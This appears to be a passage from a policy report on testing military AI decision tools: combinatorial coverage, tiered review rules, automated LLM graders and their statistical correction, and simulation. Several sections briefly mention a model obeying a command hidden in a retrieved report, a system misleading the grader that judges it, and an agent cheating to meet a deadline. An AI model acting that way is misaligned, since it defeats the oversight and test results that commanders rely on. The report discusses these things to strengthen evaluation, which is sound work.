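Another of Kuhn's examples, a standard for web browsers, is closer to military testing because people had to check the results on a screen. Exhaustive testing would have taken 36,626 tests. Covering every combination of any four settings took 1,818 tests and found all 72 failures, while covering every combination of any three took 1,342 and found only 27. The comparison is rough, since he lists most of the 1,818 tests as not run, but it shows how many failures testers can miss by covering combinations of three settings instead of four.

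AI failures may not follow the same pattern. The evidence comes from conventional software, such as browsers, servers and the code in medical devices. Kuhn suggests the pattern arises because programmers write "if" statements that mostly depend on a few variables. A neural network doesn't reach its answers through such statements, so its failures might depend on a combination of many small details.

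Even when testers have covered a combination of conditions, they know little about how often it leads to failure. If the tool fails every time three conditions coincide, one test of that combination will reveal the failure. If it fails 20% of the time, it has an 80% chance of passing that test. In Kuhn's 33 tests, each setting of three switches occurs about four times on average, and the tool would still have a 41% chance of passing all four.

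To show with 95% confidence that a tool fails less than 5% of the time at one setting of three switches, testers need 59 trials of that setting without a failure. Three switches have eight settings, so covering them all takes at least 472 tests. A well-designed set of that size could cover every setting of every group of three switches, though the 95% confidence would apply to each setting separately. Unusual combinations also appear far more often in the tests than in real operations, so testers can't use the share of tests that fail to estimate how often the tool will fail in use.

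NIST's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* describes how to calculate the share of combinations that any set of tests has covered. Testers can apply this method to past exercises, then use the next one to test the combinations that were missed.

### When an enemy chooses the conditions

A random sample weights each situation by how often it occurs, but an enemy can change that frequency. One tool might fail at random in 0.5% of cases, while another always fails in a situation that makes up 0.5% of its work. A random test would show about the same failure rate for both, but an enemy who can create that situation at will can make the second tool fail every time.

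The weighted average has the same weakness. It was 0.81% in the table of 600 trials, but an enemy who repeatedly forces decisions about screening units faces a tool that fails 10% of the time. A headquarters that expects this should plan around the worst group's figure. Because that group had only 200 trials, its true failure rate could be as high as 14%. An enemy might also find worse cases within the group that the group's average would not show.

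Combinatorial tests also leave many untested combinations for an enemy to choose from. There are 742,016 ways to choose and set four of the 34 switches. If the 33 tests cover these about as well as random tests would, they miss roughly one in ten, which is tens of thousands of combinations.

Keeping the selection secret prevents suppliers from tuning the tool to pass the cases testers will draw. It also makes it harder for an enemy to find the gaps, and the Pentagon took its test reports off the public website for a similar reason. But if the tool uses a commercial model, an enemy may be able to buy access to the same model and look for failures directly. Red-teamers have to look for failures too, and testers should report those findings separately, because a deliberate search doesn't measure how often failures happen in normal use.

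### When an agent chooses its own inputs

All four methods need a list of conditions to draw from, sort or combine. Testers can list the units an agent may move and the data feeds it may read but, as Richard and colleagues point out, not all the reallocations it could assemble from them. An agent that chose among only five actions at each of forty steps would have about 9 × 10²⁷ possible paths.

An agent also decides during the trial what information to look up. Suppose testers cut a communications link to see whether the agent's proposals get worse, and the agent responds by consulting an old logistics database. If the proposals do get worse, testers can't easily tell whether the missing link or the old database is the cause. Repeating the trial helps only if testers record what the agent consulted each time.

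The agent's language model may also treat a sentence hidden in a retrieved report as a command, even if the report is in the correct format and its numbers are plausible. A condition such as "fuel report received: yes or no" would therefore group a sabotaged report with a normal one.

The list can grow after testing ends, because some agents can take on new tools or pass work to agents that joined later, and each addition can combine with everything already there. Richard and colleagues report that recent research has largely stopped trying to cover all possible actions. Instead, testers check whether realistic trials have exercised the declared steps of the work, the rules about which tools the agent may use, and its restrictions. This task is smaller and more achievable, but it supports a claim only about those rules, not about everything the agent might do.

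### Limiting the claim to a declared mission

One reply to these problems is that testing has always been selective, since nobody has tested every flight an aircraft might make. Richard and colleagues accept this and describe the aim as finding the fewest tests that reveal the most behaviour of interest. They propose that testers first declare a mission envelope, which states the agent's role and the conditions in which the military will trust it, and then sample within that envelope. This gives testers a list to sample from, which the agent's open-ended behaviour does not provide.

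An envelope for the reallocation tool might let it advise one headquarters on up to 50 units, using six named data feeds, but not issue orders. Testers could divide those conditions into groups, test the important combinations and report a failure rate for each group. The tests would give the headquarters no assurance about cases outside the envelope.

The reply is convincing for a tool whose users and surroundings stay much the same, but gaps can remain even within the tested range. The Department of Defense warns that small changes in input can alter a model's output, so one exercise with 20 units and another with 40 may be a poor guide to what the tool does with 30.

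The limits also have to work in practice. If 5% of requests fall outside the envelope and the software recognises and refuses 90% of those, one request in 200 overall still gets an untested answer. If all those answers were wrong, a tool that fails 1% of the time inside the envelope would fail about 1.5% of the time overall. An enemy who learned which requests get through could cause more of them, so the headquarters would need to keep checking accepted requests as well as counting refusals.

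## What does tiered review save, and what does it miss?

Sampling leaves most of a tool's outputs unread, whereas tiered review gives every case a quick check and sends only some to people with scarcer skills. Armed forces can save test teams and oversight officials time by tiering systems, so that a few programmes get a full independent operational test and the rest get something lighter. They can also save graders time by tiering the outputs of one system, so that an experienced planner reads only the proposals from the reallocation tool that a junior officer or software has flagged.

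### How the Pentagon decides how much testing a system gets

The current American rules date from 9 December 2024. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) covers operational testing in general. Of its companion manuals, *DoD Manual 5000.96* (2024) covers software and 5000.101 covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

Under the instruction, each programme carries out an assessment called the risk-based level of testing, which determines how much independent testing the system needs. The assessors consider how the department plans to buy the system, which decision the tests will inform, and what data already exist. A second assessment identifies the functions that a mission depends on and how an enemy could disrupt them. For the reallocation tool, the first assessment might show that the developer's tests of the logistics feeds are good enough to reuse, and the second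 might show that proposals about screening units need separate trials.

Both manuals require the test strategy to draw on these assessments, but neither the manuals nor the instruction defines fixed levels with a number of trials or testers for each. The people on the programme therefore have to judge how much testing is enough. The programme manager sets up a test team that includes the service's independent test organisation, users, safety officers and, where appropriate, AI experts. This team carries out the assessments, but the manager directs and funds the second one. The manager, whose job is to deliver the system, thus has a say in how closely testers examine it.

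The Pentagon's operational test office provides an outside check, but only for programmes on its oversight list. Apart from programmes that the law puts on the list, the office can add one for any of three reasons:

- It costs as much as a major programme, or could.
- Congress or the department takes a strong interest in it.
- It provides a critical warfighting capability, or significantly changes an existing system.

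The cost of AI software is a poor guide to its risk. A planning tool built on a commercial model may cost far less than a warship and still influence where a fleet goes. It would get on the list only if someone recognised its importance.

The depth of testing can also vary between releases of the same software. An important release may get a full initial operational test, while a less important one gets a shorter operational assessment. The service's test organisation decides which, and the test office must approve the choice for listed programmes. The instruction bars software programmes from replacing the full test with an assessment, so the shorter option presumably only postpones the full test.

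Under the instruction, the programme manager is to agree with the testers on what will trigger more testing, such as the passage of time or a change of mission. The Department of Defense's AI manual also calls for a plan to monitor changes in the system's design or surroundings. Under the software manual, testers must run independent tests whenever development data are insufficient to judge how the system would perform in operations. But under the same manual, they are to work alongside the developers only "as resources allow". A short-staffed test organisation will collect less usable data during development, so it should have to do more independent testing later with the same few people. It may be tempted to decide instead that the developer's data are sufficient.

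The AI manual excludes generative AI, so a reallocation tool built on a language model would fall under the general instruction and the software manual. It would not have to meet the AI manual's requirements for test data that developers never see and for detailed checks of how well users can predict what the system will do. A programme could adopt these practices voluntarily, but the tool would have fewer AI-specific rules to meet than an image classifier, even though it is harder to test.

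The rules still appear to be in force. The test office's web page *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information* listed the instruction and its manuals, including those on AI and software, in March 2026. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* listed the instruction in June 2026 and showed no successor. An instruction that the Department of War issued under its new name also requires testing under 5000.98 and the software manual. DoDI 5000.98 gives the AI manual's number as 5000.97, but the department published the manual as 5000.101.

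### The British approach

The British Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, applies to every defence project that includes AI. According to the law firm Burges Salmon's *Implementing Dependable AI in Defence*, an ethical risk assessment determines the level of approval a project needs. *The UK's AI Principles*, part of a training tool made with the government's defence laboratory, describes "tiered referral levels". The American assessment determines how much independent testing a system gets, whereas the British one determines who has to accept the risk. A programme needs to determine both, since a senior official can approve a badly tested system and a well-tested system can still be too dangerous to use.

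JSP 936 does not list acceptable and unacceptable kinds of system. The ministry's position is that compliance depends on how a system does something, and that choices at any point in its life can change whether it complies. This makes it harder to put a system in a low tier because of its name, but someone has to examine each system individually, which takes longer than checking a list.

UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI* says that each major organisation in the Ministry of Defence has appointed a senior officer to oversee compliance. The ministry calls the first part of JSP 936 its principal policy framework for AI, and a review is due by November 2026. The second part, which contains the toolkit for assessing risk, was not public in July 2025, according to *Supporting Resources*, another page of the training tool. In 2024 the ministry described the framework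 as an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools were unfinished, so the written rules may be stricter than the practice.

### Sending only flagged outputs to experts

Suppose a tool produces 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are harmful. A first check flags 1,000 outputs and catches 90 of the harmful ones.

| | Outputs | Harmful outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and sent to experts | 1,000 | 90 |
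| Not flagged | 9,000 | 10 |
| Total | 10,000 | 100 |

Experts who spend half an hour on each output would need 5,000 hours to read everything, but only 500 to read what the first check flagged. Even if they recognise every harmful output they read, they will miss ten that the first check did not flag.

In practice, nobody would know that the first check missed ten harmful outputs. Experts would find the 90 it caught, but to estimate how many it missed, they would also have to read outputs it did not flag. About one in 900 of these is harmful, so they would have to read 2,700 to expect to find three.

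Reading the sample takes 1,350 hours, almost three times as long as reading the flagged outputs, and uses up 30% of the 4,500 hours that tiering saved. The experts now read 3,700 outputs in total instead of 1,000. The result is also imprecise. If the experts find three harmful outputs in the sample, the first check could plausibly have missed between 3 and 26, which means it caught between 78% and 97% of the harmful outputs.

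Reading a smaller sample takes less expert time but can be falsely reassuring. If experts read 300 unflagged outputs, they have a 71% chance of finding nothing harmful. If they find none, the first check could still have missed as many as 88 harmful outputs, about half of the total.

Checking takes less effort per output when the tool produces more outputs, because the size of the random sample needed hardly depends on the total. If the tool, the first check and the work stay the same, a sample of 2,700 can remain valid well beyond the first 10,000 outputs.

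| Total outputs | Flagged | Unflagged sample | Share that experts read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 2,700 | 37% |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 2,700 | 13% |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 2,700 | 10% |

A headquarters that receives 1,000 proposals a day would take about three months to reach 100,000. If the supplier replaces the model every three months, the headquarters would need a new sample about as often. Its experts would then keep reading about 13% of the outputs instead of getting down to 10%.

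The first check also takes time. A junior officer who spends three minutes on each output would need 500 hours to check all 10,000. Software would be faster, but how often it catches harmful outputs depends on how well automated graders work.

### What experts notice when they see only flagged cases

Experts also miss things, and in the picture-search experiments people missed more targets when targets were rare. In the example above, 1% of all outputs are harmful, but 9% of the flagged ones are. Experts may therefore catch a larger share of the harmful outputs when they read only flagged outputs.

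If experts read all 10,000 outputs and caught 70% of the 100 harmful ones, they would find 70. If they read only the flagged outputs and caught 80% of the 90 harmful ones there, they would find 72. Tiered review could then match full review with a tenth of the expert reading. This assumes that judging plans is like searching pictures, which it may not be. A flag might also make experts reject sound outputs because they expect to find something wrong.

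The same effect makes the unflagged sample harder to judge, because harmful outputs are so rare there. If experts catch only half of those in the sample, they will find one or two instead of three and conclude that the first check misses about half as many harmful outputs as it does. One remedy is to mix the sample with the flagged outputs and hide which is which. About 93 of the 3,700 combined outputs, or 2.5%, would then be harmful, and the experts would also have to judge each output without relying on the flag.

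Experts who never see unflagged outputs can't discover a kind of failure that the first check doesn't recognise. Suppose an update makes the tool produce another 50 harmful outputs, of a new kind that the first check doesn't flag. The experts would still receive about 1,000 outputs and find about 90 harmful ones, so their results would look normal while misses rose from 10 to 60. If the programme then used the experts' decisions to improve the first check, the check would get better at finding the kinds of failure it already catches.

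The reallocation tool's maintenance and screening moves could cause this problem, because they look the same in its data. If a first check that relied on those data passed both, the screening move would never reach the planner who could see what was wrong with it.

### How a serious system ends up in a low tier

Tiered review fails when a high-risk system gets only a light check. This can happen when officials judge risk by a system's label instead of its use. A programme might classify a language model as an office tool because most people use it to summarise meetings. But if a headquarters uses the same model to summarise reports about a possible target, an omission in the summary could contribute to an unlawful strike.

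The term "decision support" can hide the same problem. Autonomous weapons go before a special review panel, but a tool that only recommends targets may not. If officers approve nearly everything the tool recommends, the two may differ little in practice. The Department of Defense's AI manual says testing should vary with the AI model's role and how it fits into people's work. These two factors are a better basis for tiering than the product's name.

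The choice of acquisition route can also reduce scrutiny. The instruction provides for follow-on operational testing when a system changes, its performance declines or it gets a new mission, but it makes exceptions for urgent purchases and rapid-prototyping programmes. An urgent programme still needs a plan for an assessment after deployment, and a prototype that goes straight into service needs a demonstration as thorough as an initial operational test. Even so, a programme manager who wants to avoid repeated tests has a reason to prefer these routes. That motive is hard to distinguish from an honest wish to get equipment to troops sooner.

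Involving testers when the programme chooses its route would help, because they could object before the choice is final. GAO recommended that the department revise its policies to require that testers be involved in acquisition strategies. This was one of 13 recommendations in the audit, of which the department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

A correctly classified system can end up in the wrong tier when people start using it differently. Staff might begin by using an agent to format readiness reports, then ask it which units are ready, then ask which unit to send. This can happen without a new version, so a rule that reviews the tier only at each update would miss it. The instruction gives a change of mission as a possible trigger for testing, but the manager responsible for a general-purpose tool may not know that one headquarters has changed how it uses the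 tool. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) ask more broadly whether existing acquisition routes can keep pace with systems that depend on changing data and models.

If 3% of a hundred low-tier tools move into serious use each year, about nine will have done so after three years. Checking ten tools at random would find at least one of the nine 63% of the time, but on average it would find only about one. Checking how people use a tool is much quicker than testing it. One person could spend an hour with each tool's users and cover all hundred in about three weeks. It is therefore realistic to check every system's classification, though checking every unflagged output would defeat the purpose of tiering.

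### Why uniform review can be worse

Mistakes in tiering are not enough reason to give every system the same review. Suppose a department has 100 AI systems, of which 20 could cause serious harm. A full operational test takes a team 40 working days, and a light check takes two. Ten teams that each work 200 days a year have 2,000 working days in total.

If the teams divide their time equally, every system gets 20 days, which is half of what the serious systems need and far more than a meeting summariser needs. With tiers, the 20 full tests take 800 days and the 80 light checks take 160. That leaves 1,040 days, enough to give full tests to another 26 systems chosen at random from the lower tier.

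If officials mistake a serious system for a routine one, it gets two days of testing instead of 20, unless it is randomly selected for extra tests. If two serious systems are in the lower tier, the extra tests have about a 55% chance of including at least one of them. Tiering is still the better choice if officials can recognise most serious systems and 20 days is too short for a useful operational test. It is much less attractive if they have to guess which systems are serious, or if a short test would reveal most of the important failures.

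The argument for uniform review is stronger when testers know little about a new kind of system. They could first give all early agents the same test and use the results to identify which features predict serious failures. Tiers set before then would mostly reflect officials' expectations.

### What a tiering scheme should record

A programme should record why it placed each system in its tier. The record should cover how people use the system, what could happen if the system is wrong, whether someone can correct a mistake in time, and what the system can do without approval. It should also include who made the decision and when. Another tester could then apply the same criteria independently, and frequent disagreement would show that the criteria were too vague.

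The programme should record how the first check decides which outputs to flag, how many unflagged outputs experts read, how it chose them, and how many were harmful. It should keep the random sample of unflagged outputs separate from any that experts picked because they looked suspicious. Otherwise, it can't tell from the results how often the first check misses harmful outputs.

The programme also needs to decide in advance what will move a system or an output to a higher tier. A system might move up when users connect it to a new data feed, when its answers begin to appear in orders, or when it gains the power to act by itself. People outside the programme should be able to request a move, since users may notice a change before the manager does.

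In the example with ten misses, experts would find about three harmful outputs on average in the sample of 2,700. The programme could agree to send more outputs to experts if they find seven or more. If the first check were still missing only ten, experts would find that many about 1% of the time. If misses had risen to 30, they would find seven or more 84% of the time, provided that they recognised every harmful output in the sample.

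Moving a system to a lower review tier should require more evidence than moving it to a higher one. An unnecessary move up takes a few weeks of a test team's time, but a system moved down by mistake may go into combat with only a light check. The department will then collect less of the evidence that could reveal the mistake. A low number of reported failures is a weak reason to lower a system's tier, because few people may have been looking for them.

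## Can automated graders and simulation replace human reviewers?

An automated grader could cut the first check in tiered review from minutes to seconds. A programme might even let software judge every output, so that its experts read none. Before doing either, it needs to measure how often the software is wrong, which also takes human work.

Ordinary software can detect violations of exact rules, such as when the reallocation tool proposes a unit that is already committed elsewhere. It can't determine whether a plan is sound, so developers increasingly use a language model for that.

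### How a language model grades an output

Developers give the model an output to judge, background information and a rubric (a written list of criteria). They ask for the answer in a fixed form, such as "acceptable" or "unacceptable", and other software counts the answers. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines such a grader as a function that turns an output and a supplied context into a verdict. A grader for the reallocation tool might receive each proposal along with the commander's orders, the units' status and a rubric for judging whether the move leaves any force without cover.

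The grader can't consider anything missing from that context. If the orders don't give the time of the attack, it can't identify why moving the screening unit is dangerous. Newer graders can first run their own checks, such as looking up the attack plan. But if a grader consults the same outdated database as the tool, it will repeat the tool's mistake.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists several systematic errors in automated graders, including sensitivity to the wording of their instructions. The measured failure rate may therefore depend on whether a grader is told to check that a proposal is "reasonable" or that it leaves no unit uncovered for more than ten minutes. Most evaluators still treat the grades as true or adjust them with rules of thumb.

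Chance also affects a grader's verdicts. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, flipped 8% of its verdicts at a temperature of 1. Correcting for a known bias can also make the grades worse. Language models tend to prefer longer answers, which are sometimes better. On a data set with seven answers to each question, the grading method found 58% of the two top-ranked answers without a correction for length and 52% with one.

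Graders of agents have to judge whole runs instead of single answers. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù et al., 2025) compared the verdicts of 12 language-model graders with those of experts on 1,302 runs by agents that carry out tasks on websites. No grader was best on every set of tasks, and roughly 30% or more of the runs that each one marked as successful had failed. Rule-based checks tended to miss successes, presumably because an agent can finish a task in a way that the rules don't cover. Newer models may grade better, but a programme would have to measure that on its own tool.

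Testers also have to decide what counts as success. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Its June 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating. A more accurate grader would not settle which figure to use. A headquarters would face the same kind of decision if a tool met a deadline by recording late units as having arrived.

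A system can also mislead the grader that judges it, so error rates measured on ordinary outputs may be too optimistic.

### Correcting the reported failure rate

Suppose an automated grader marks 5% of the reallocation tool's proposals as failures. People have checked some of its verdicts and found that it catches 80% of real failures and clears 97% of good proposals. If those rates are right, the tool's true failure rate is about 2.6%.

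The reported rate includes both real failures and false alarms. If the tool fails at rate *p*, and the grader catches a share *d* of failures and clears a share *c* of good proposals, then:

reported rate = *dp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives:

*p* = (reported rate + *c* − 1) / (*d* + *c* − 1) = (0.05 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) ≈ 0.026

Of 10,000 proposals, about 260 would be failures. The grader would catch 208 of them but also wrongly reject 292 of the 9,740 good proposals, so more than half of its 500 rejections would be mistakes.

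Epidemiologists have long used this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to language-model graders in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation.

When failures are rare, the answer depends much more on *c* than on *d*. The table shows what a reported rate of 5% would mean with slightly different graders.

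| Real failures caught | Good proposals cleared | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 97% | 2.6% |
| 70% | 97% | 3.0% |
| 90% | 97% | 2.3% |
| 80% | 96% | 1.3% |
| 80% | 98% | 3.8% |

A ten-point error in the estimate of the grader's accuracy on bad proposals changes the corrected rate little, but a one-point error in the estimate for good proposals can halve it. If the grader clears only 95% of good proposals, the corrected rate is zero.

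People have to measure both accuracies, and any uncertainty in those measurements carries over to the corrected rate. Suppose a programme can collect 1,100 human labels, which take 550 hours at half an hour each. Lee and colleagues' rule would assign about 970 labels to good proposals and 130 to failures. The corrected rate would then be 2.6%, plus or minus 1.4 percentage points, even if the software graded an unlimited number of proposals. Splitting the labels evenly would widen the margin to 1.8 points.

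If the same people read 1,100 proposals at random and ignored the software, their margin would be about 0.9 points. The correction gives a wider margin because it uses all the labels to measure the grader.

Lee and colleagues found the same problem with real graders. They tested seven on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. None of the corrected results was as precise as using the same number of human labels alone, although the strongest graders, such as Claude Opus 4.6, came close. In a separate test with GPT-4.1 mini, the correction removed most of the bias, but the 95% confidence intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, the same grader was accurate enough to beat human labelling.

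Under their formula, a grader that is equally good at recognising failures and good outputs has to be right about 85% of the time to beat human labelling if half of the outputs are failures, and about 99% of the time if 1% are failures.

### When the grader's accuracy changes

One large advantage of the correction is that a programme can reuse the two accuracies even if the tool starts failing more or less often, as long as the grader still treats each kind of output as it did before.

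Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when a grader is more accurate on one model's answers than on another's. Two models answered exam questions and two graded the answers. Fiedler measured a grader's quality as *d* + *c* − 1, the denominator of the correction formula, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.38 on the first model's answers but only 0.09 on the second's. Correcting both models' results with one set of human labels made the better model look worse, with high apparent confidence.

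The same thing could happen to the reallocation tool. Suppose an update reduces the tool's true failure rate from 5% to 4% but also changes how the tool explains its proposals, and the grader now clears only 95% of good proposals. The grader would report a failure rate of 8%. Testers who still used the grader's old accuracy figures would correct this to 6.5% and conclude that the update had made the tool worse.

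They could avoid this by remeasuring the accuracies for each version, but that takes more human labels and possibly the same experts. *EuroExec* (2026), which tests language models on business executives' decisions, warns that newer models become steadily harder to add to an expert evaluation as the organisers lose access to the original experts.

### Adding machine grades to human labels

Prediction-powered inference makes better use of human labels. People label a small random sample of the tool's outputs, and software grades both that sample and a much larger pool. The human labels give an estimate of the failure rate, and the software's grades show whether the sample happened to contain a larger share of suspicious outputs than the pool.

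Suppose people read 1,000 random proposals and find 26 failures, or 2.6%. The software rejects 5.2% of the same proposals, but only 5.0% of a pool of 100,000. The sample probably contained slightly more failures than normal, so testers lower their estimate by part of the difference:

estimate = human rate + *w* × (software's rate in the pool − software's rate in the sample)

= 2.6% + 0.41 × (5.0% − 5.2%) ≈ 2.5%

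The best weight, *w*, depends on how closely the software's verdicts follow the human ones, and is 0.41 for the grader in this example. A weight of 1 would make the estimate less precise than the human labels alone, because the software's errors would add more noise than the weighting removed.

If machine grades are plentiful and testers use the best weight, the method multiplies the value of each human label by:

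gain = 1 / (1 − *r*²)

Here *r* is the correlation between the software's verdicts and the human ones. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

| Correlation | Gain | 300 human labels do the work of |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 330 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 400 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 590 |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 830 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 1,580 |

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that no other unbiased method can get more out of the same pass-or-fail grades and random sample of labels. It also shows that the agreement rate, which can mislead testers about human graders, does not show how much an automated grader helps. If a tool fails 2.6% of the time, software that rejects 2.6% of its proposals at random will agree with the correct verdict about 95% of the time, but its correlation with that verdict is zero, so it adds nothing.

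For the grader that catches 80% of failures and clears 97% of good proposals, the correlation is about 0.56. The 1,100 human labels would then give as precise an estimate as about 1,600 labels alone. The margin of error would be about 0.8 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for the 1,100 labels alone and 1.4 for the correction formula.

The outputs that people label must be sampled from those the programme wants to make a claim about, so testers can't reuse labels from an older version of the system or from a set of unusually hard cases. The method also treats human labels as correct, so more machine grades won't reveal the failures that people miss.

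### Why better tools gain less

Dorner and colleagues also prove a stricter limit for cases where the grader is right at least half the time, but no more often than the tool succeeds. Here *r*² can't exceed one half, so the gain can't exceed two. However many outputs the software grades, the programme still needs at least half the human labels it would need without the software.

If the tool fails 2.6% of the time, a grader that approves everything is right 97.4% of the time. The grader in the running example is right only 96.6% of the time, because it misses 52 failures in 10,000 proposals and wrongly rejects 292 good ones. It still provides some information, but the gain is only about 1.5.

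The gain shrinks further as the tool improves, because false alarms increasingly outnumber real failures. The next table uses the same grader and varies only the tool.

| Tool's true failure rate | Gain | 300 human labels do the work of |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 | 680 |
| 5% | 1.8 | 540 |
| 2.6% | 1.5 | 440 |
| 1% | 1.2 | 360 |
| 0.1% | 1.02 | 306 |

An automated grader therefore saves the least human review on the claims that need the most trials. It would have to make far fewer than one mistake per thousand trials to help much with a tool that fails 0.1% of the time.

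Dorner and colleagues' experiments with the leading models of 2024 agreed with the proof. On a multiple-choice exam and a chatbot test, the greatest possible gain stayed below a factor of two, except when leading models graded a much weaker one. Letting the grader give a probability instead of a pass or fail helped a little, but the gain still did not exceed two when the model under test was better than the grader.

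They also found that a fairly accurate grader can rank models in the wrong order. GPT-4 answered 84% of the exam questions correctly, but using its answers to grade other models heavily distorted their ranking. When a better model correctly answers a question that the grader gets wrong, the grader marks the correct answer wrong.

The proof covers current graders as well as old ones, but it assumes that judging an output is about as hard as producing it, which may not be true of every task. Finding a good plan for fifty units is difficult, but checking whether a plan uncovers an attack may be fairly easy for a grader that has the attack plan. If such a grader made half as many mistakes as the tool, the maximum gain would rise from two to four. A specialised grader could do better still if the programme had many labelled examples to train it on. Such an advantage is harder to imagine for proportionality,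 where deciding whether a strike is lawful may be as hard for the grader as for the tool.

The proof also assumes that people label a random sample. Dividing the outputs into groups before sampling might help, but it rarely raised the gain above two when Dorner and colleagues tested it on models at least as good as the grader.

### Simulation and digital twins

Automated graders reduce how much people have to read, and simulation reduces the number of exercises. The US Army models its vehicle test ranges digitally, and its officials told GAO that they can run far more tests this way than on a physical range. They can also simulate weather that isn't present on the day.

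Simulation can make grading easier too. In a simulated battle, testers know where every unit is, so software can check whether an attack lost its cover, and no one has to read the proposal. That check is only as reliable as the simulation of what the enemy would have done next.

Freeman, Robert and Wojton, in *The Impact of Generative AI on Test & Evaluation*, suggest that generative AI could write the scenarios and supply synthetic data. Testers could then run thousands of randomised simulations to look for rare failures. All three work on defence testing or software, and they still recommend that experts review and score generative AI's outputs. If similar language models run the tool, write the scenarios and grade the results, they may share blind spots, and a situation that one of them misses may never appear in the test.

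A digital twin is a virtual model of a particular system that engineers keep up to date with data from the real one. In December 2025, GAO reported that the Air Force, Army and Navy had not considered using digital twins for repeated testing during development in any of the acquisition strategies and test plans it reviewed. The audit covered eight weapons programmes, so it doesn't show how AI software programmes use simulation, but those programmes could easily face the obstacles GAO found.

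One obstacle is that contractors often hold the models. Air Force testers said that getting models and data from a contractor had sometimes taken an extra year of negotiation, while the Pentagon wants new AI models to reach users within 30 days. Some programmes also can't afford the tools. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found no common standards for representing systems and their surroundings digitally, so testers might struggle to connect one company's digital twin of a drone to another's simulated headquarters.

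GAO recommended involving testers early, which would give them a say in the use of digital twins. The Pentagon agreed to write this into its acquisition policy, but said its testing policies could not require it until that was done. The Navy saw value in digital twins but preferred to wait for the department's new rules. In November 2025, Hegseth ordered the department to modernise its test infrastructure and reduce test oversight, too late for GAO to assess the effects.

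### Checking a simulation against reality

Testers validate a simulation by comparing its predictions with real events that its builders did not use to create it. Suppose the reallocation tool fails in 2% of 10,000 simulated trials, with a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points. In a live exercise with 100 independent trials, it fails twice, which is also 2%.

Two failures in 100 trials match the simulation's failure rate, but they are compatible with any true rate from about 0.2% to 7%, so the simulation could be badly wrong without the exercise revealing it. Running another 90,000 simulated trials would reduce the simulation's own margin of error but would not narrow that range.

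Testers can learn more by running the same situations live and in simulation, then checking whether the same ones fail. The formula for prediction-powered inference works for any cheap substitute for a true verdict, so it can also combine many simulated trials with a few live ones. If the live and simulated results had a correlation of 0.5, 90 live trials combined with many simulated ones would give an estimate about as precise as 120 live trials alone. That would help a programme that can get only twenty officers for an exercise, but it would still need those officers for the live trials.

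### Simulated operators

The officers are harder to simulate than their surroundings. Helmer and colleagues warned that in 2024 there was no validated way to simulate officers, and Helmer saw fundamental gaps in the ability to predict how people behave even with simple systems. He also knew of no demonstrated way around the small number of cases that people can run.

An unvalidated model could mislead testers about Tool A. If simulated officers caught 70% of the tool's wrong proposals, while real officers catch 20%, and both made the same number of mistaken refusals, testers would count 34 failures instead of 59. Running more simulated trials would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

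Language models have improved a great deal since 2024, and testers could now use one to play a staff officer. They would still have to check whether it makes the same decisions as real officers who see the same proposals, and whether it catches planted errors as often. The comparison might not stay valid for long. Richard and colleagues point out that fielding an agent changes who makes decisions and who talks to whom, which can change the team's performance even if the technology stays the same. A model that matches officers in their first month with the tool may not match them after a year.

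Testers can use simulated officers, even unrealistic ones, to work out how well real officers would have to perform. Suppose a headquarters will accept no more than 30 failures in 1,000 proposals from Tool A. Mistaken refusals account for 19, so no more than 11 of the 50 wrong proposals can get through, and officers would have to catch at least 78% of them. Testers could then use their few human participants to find out whether officers can do that.

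### Which jobs software can take over

Automated graders are most useful when testers want to find failures and don't need to know how common they are. In the example with 10,000 proposals, people who read only the 500 that the software rejected would find 208 failures in 250 hours, or one every 72 minutes. Reading proposals at random, they would find one about every 19 hours. The software would miss 52 failures, but the testers wouldn't be using the results to estimate the failure rate.

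Those 52 failures matter more in triage because they are among the 9,500 proposals that no expert would normally read. The software can take over the first check, but experts still have to sample what it approves, as in any two-stage review.

For regression checks, which test whether an update has made a tool worse, testers can run both versions on the same cases and use the same automated grader. The grader's errors largely cancel out if it treats both versions alike. With the grader in the example, a true fall in the failure rate from 5% to 4% would appear as a fall of 0.77 percentage points, so the direction would be right. Fiedler recommends measuring the grader's accuracy separately on each version before trusting such a comparison. Trusting it requires finding no clear difference in accuracy, but that finding doesn't prove the grader is equally accurate on both.

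Certification is the hardest use for automated graders, because a missed failure can make an official claim false. Software can still do much of the reading if people recheck everything it rejects. False alarms then take only a little time to correct, and staff need to know only how often the software catches real failures.

Suppose the grading software caught 104 of 130 known failures, or 80%. Its true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 72%, so supporting the 1% claim would take 415 trials without a confirmed failure instead of 299. The software would reject about a dozen good proposals, which people could recheck in six hours. Confirming the 130 known failures would take them another 65 hours, for a total of 71 hours, compared with 150 if people graded everything.

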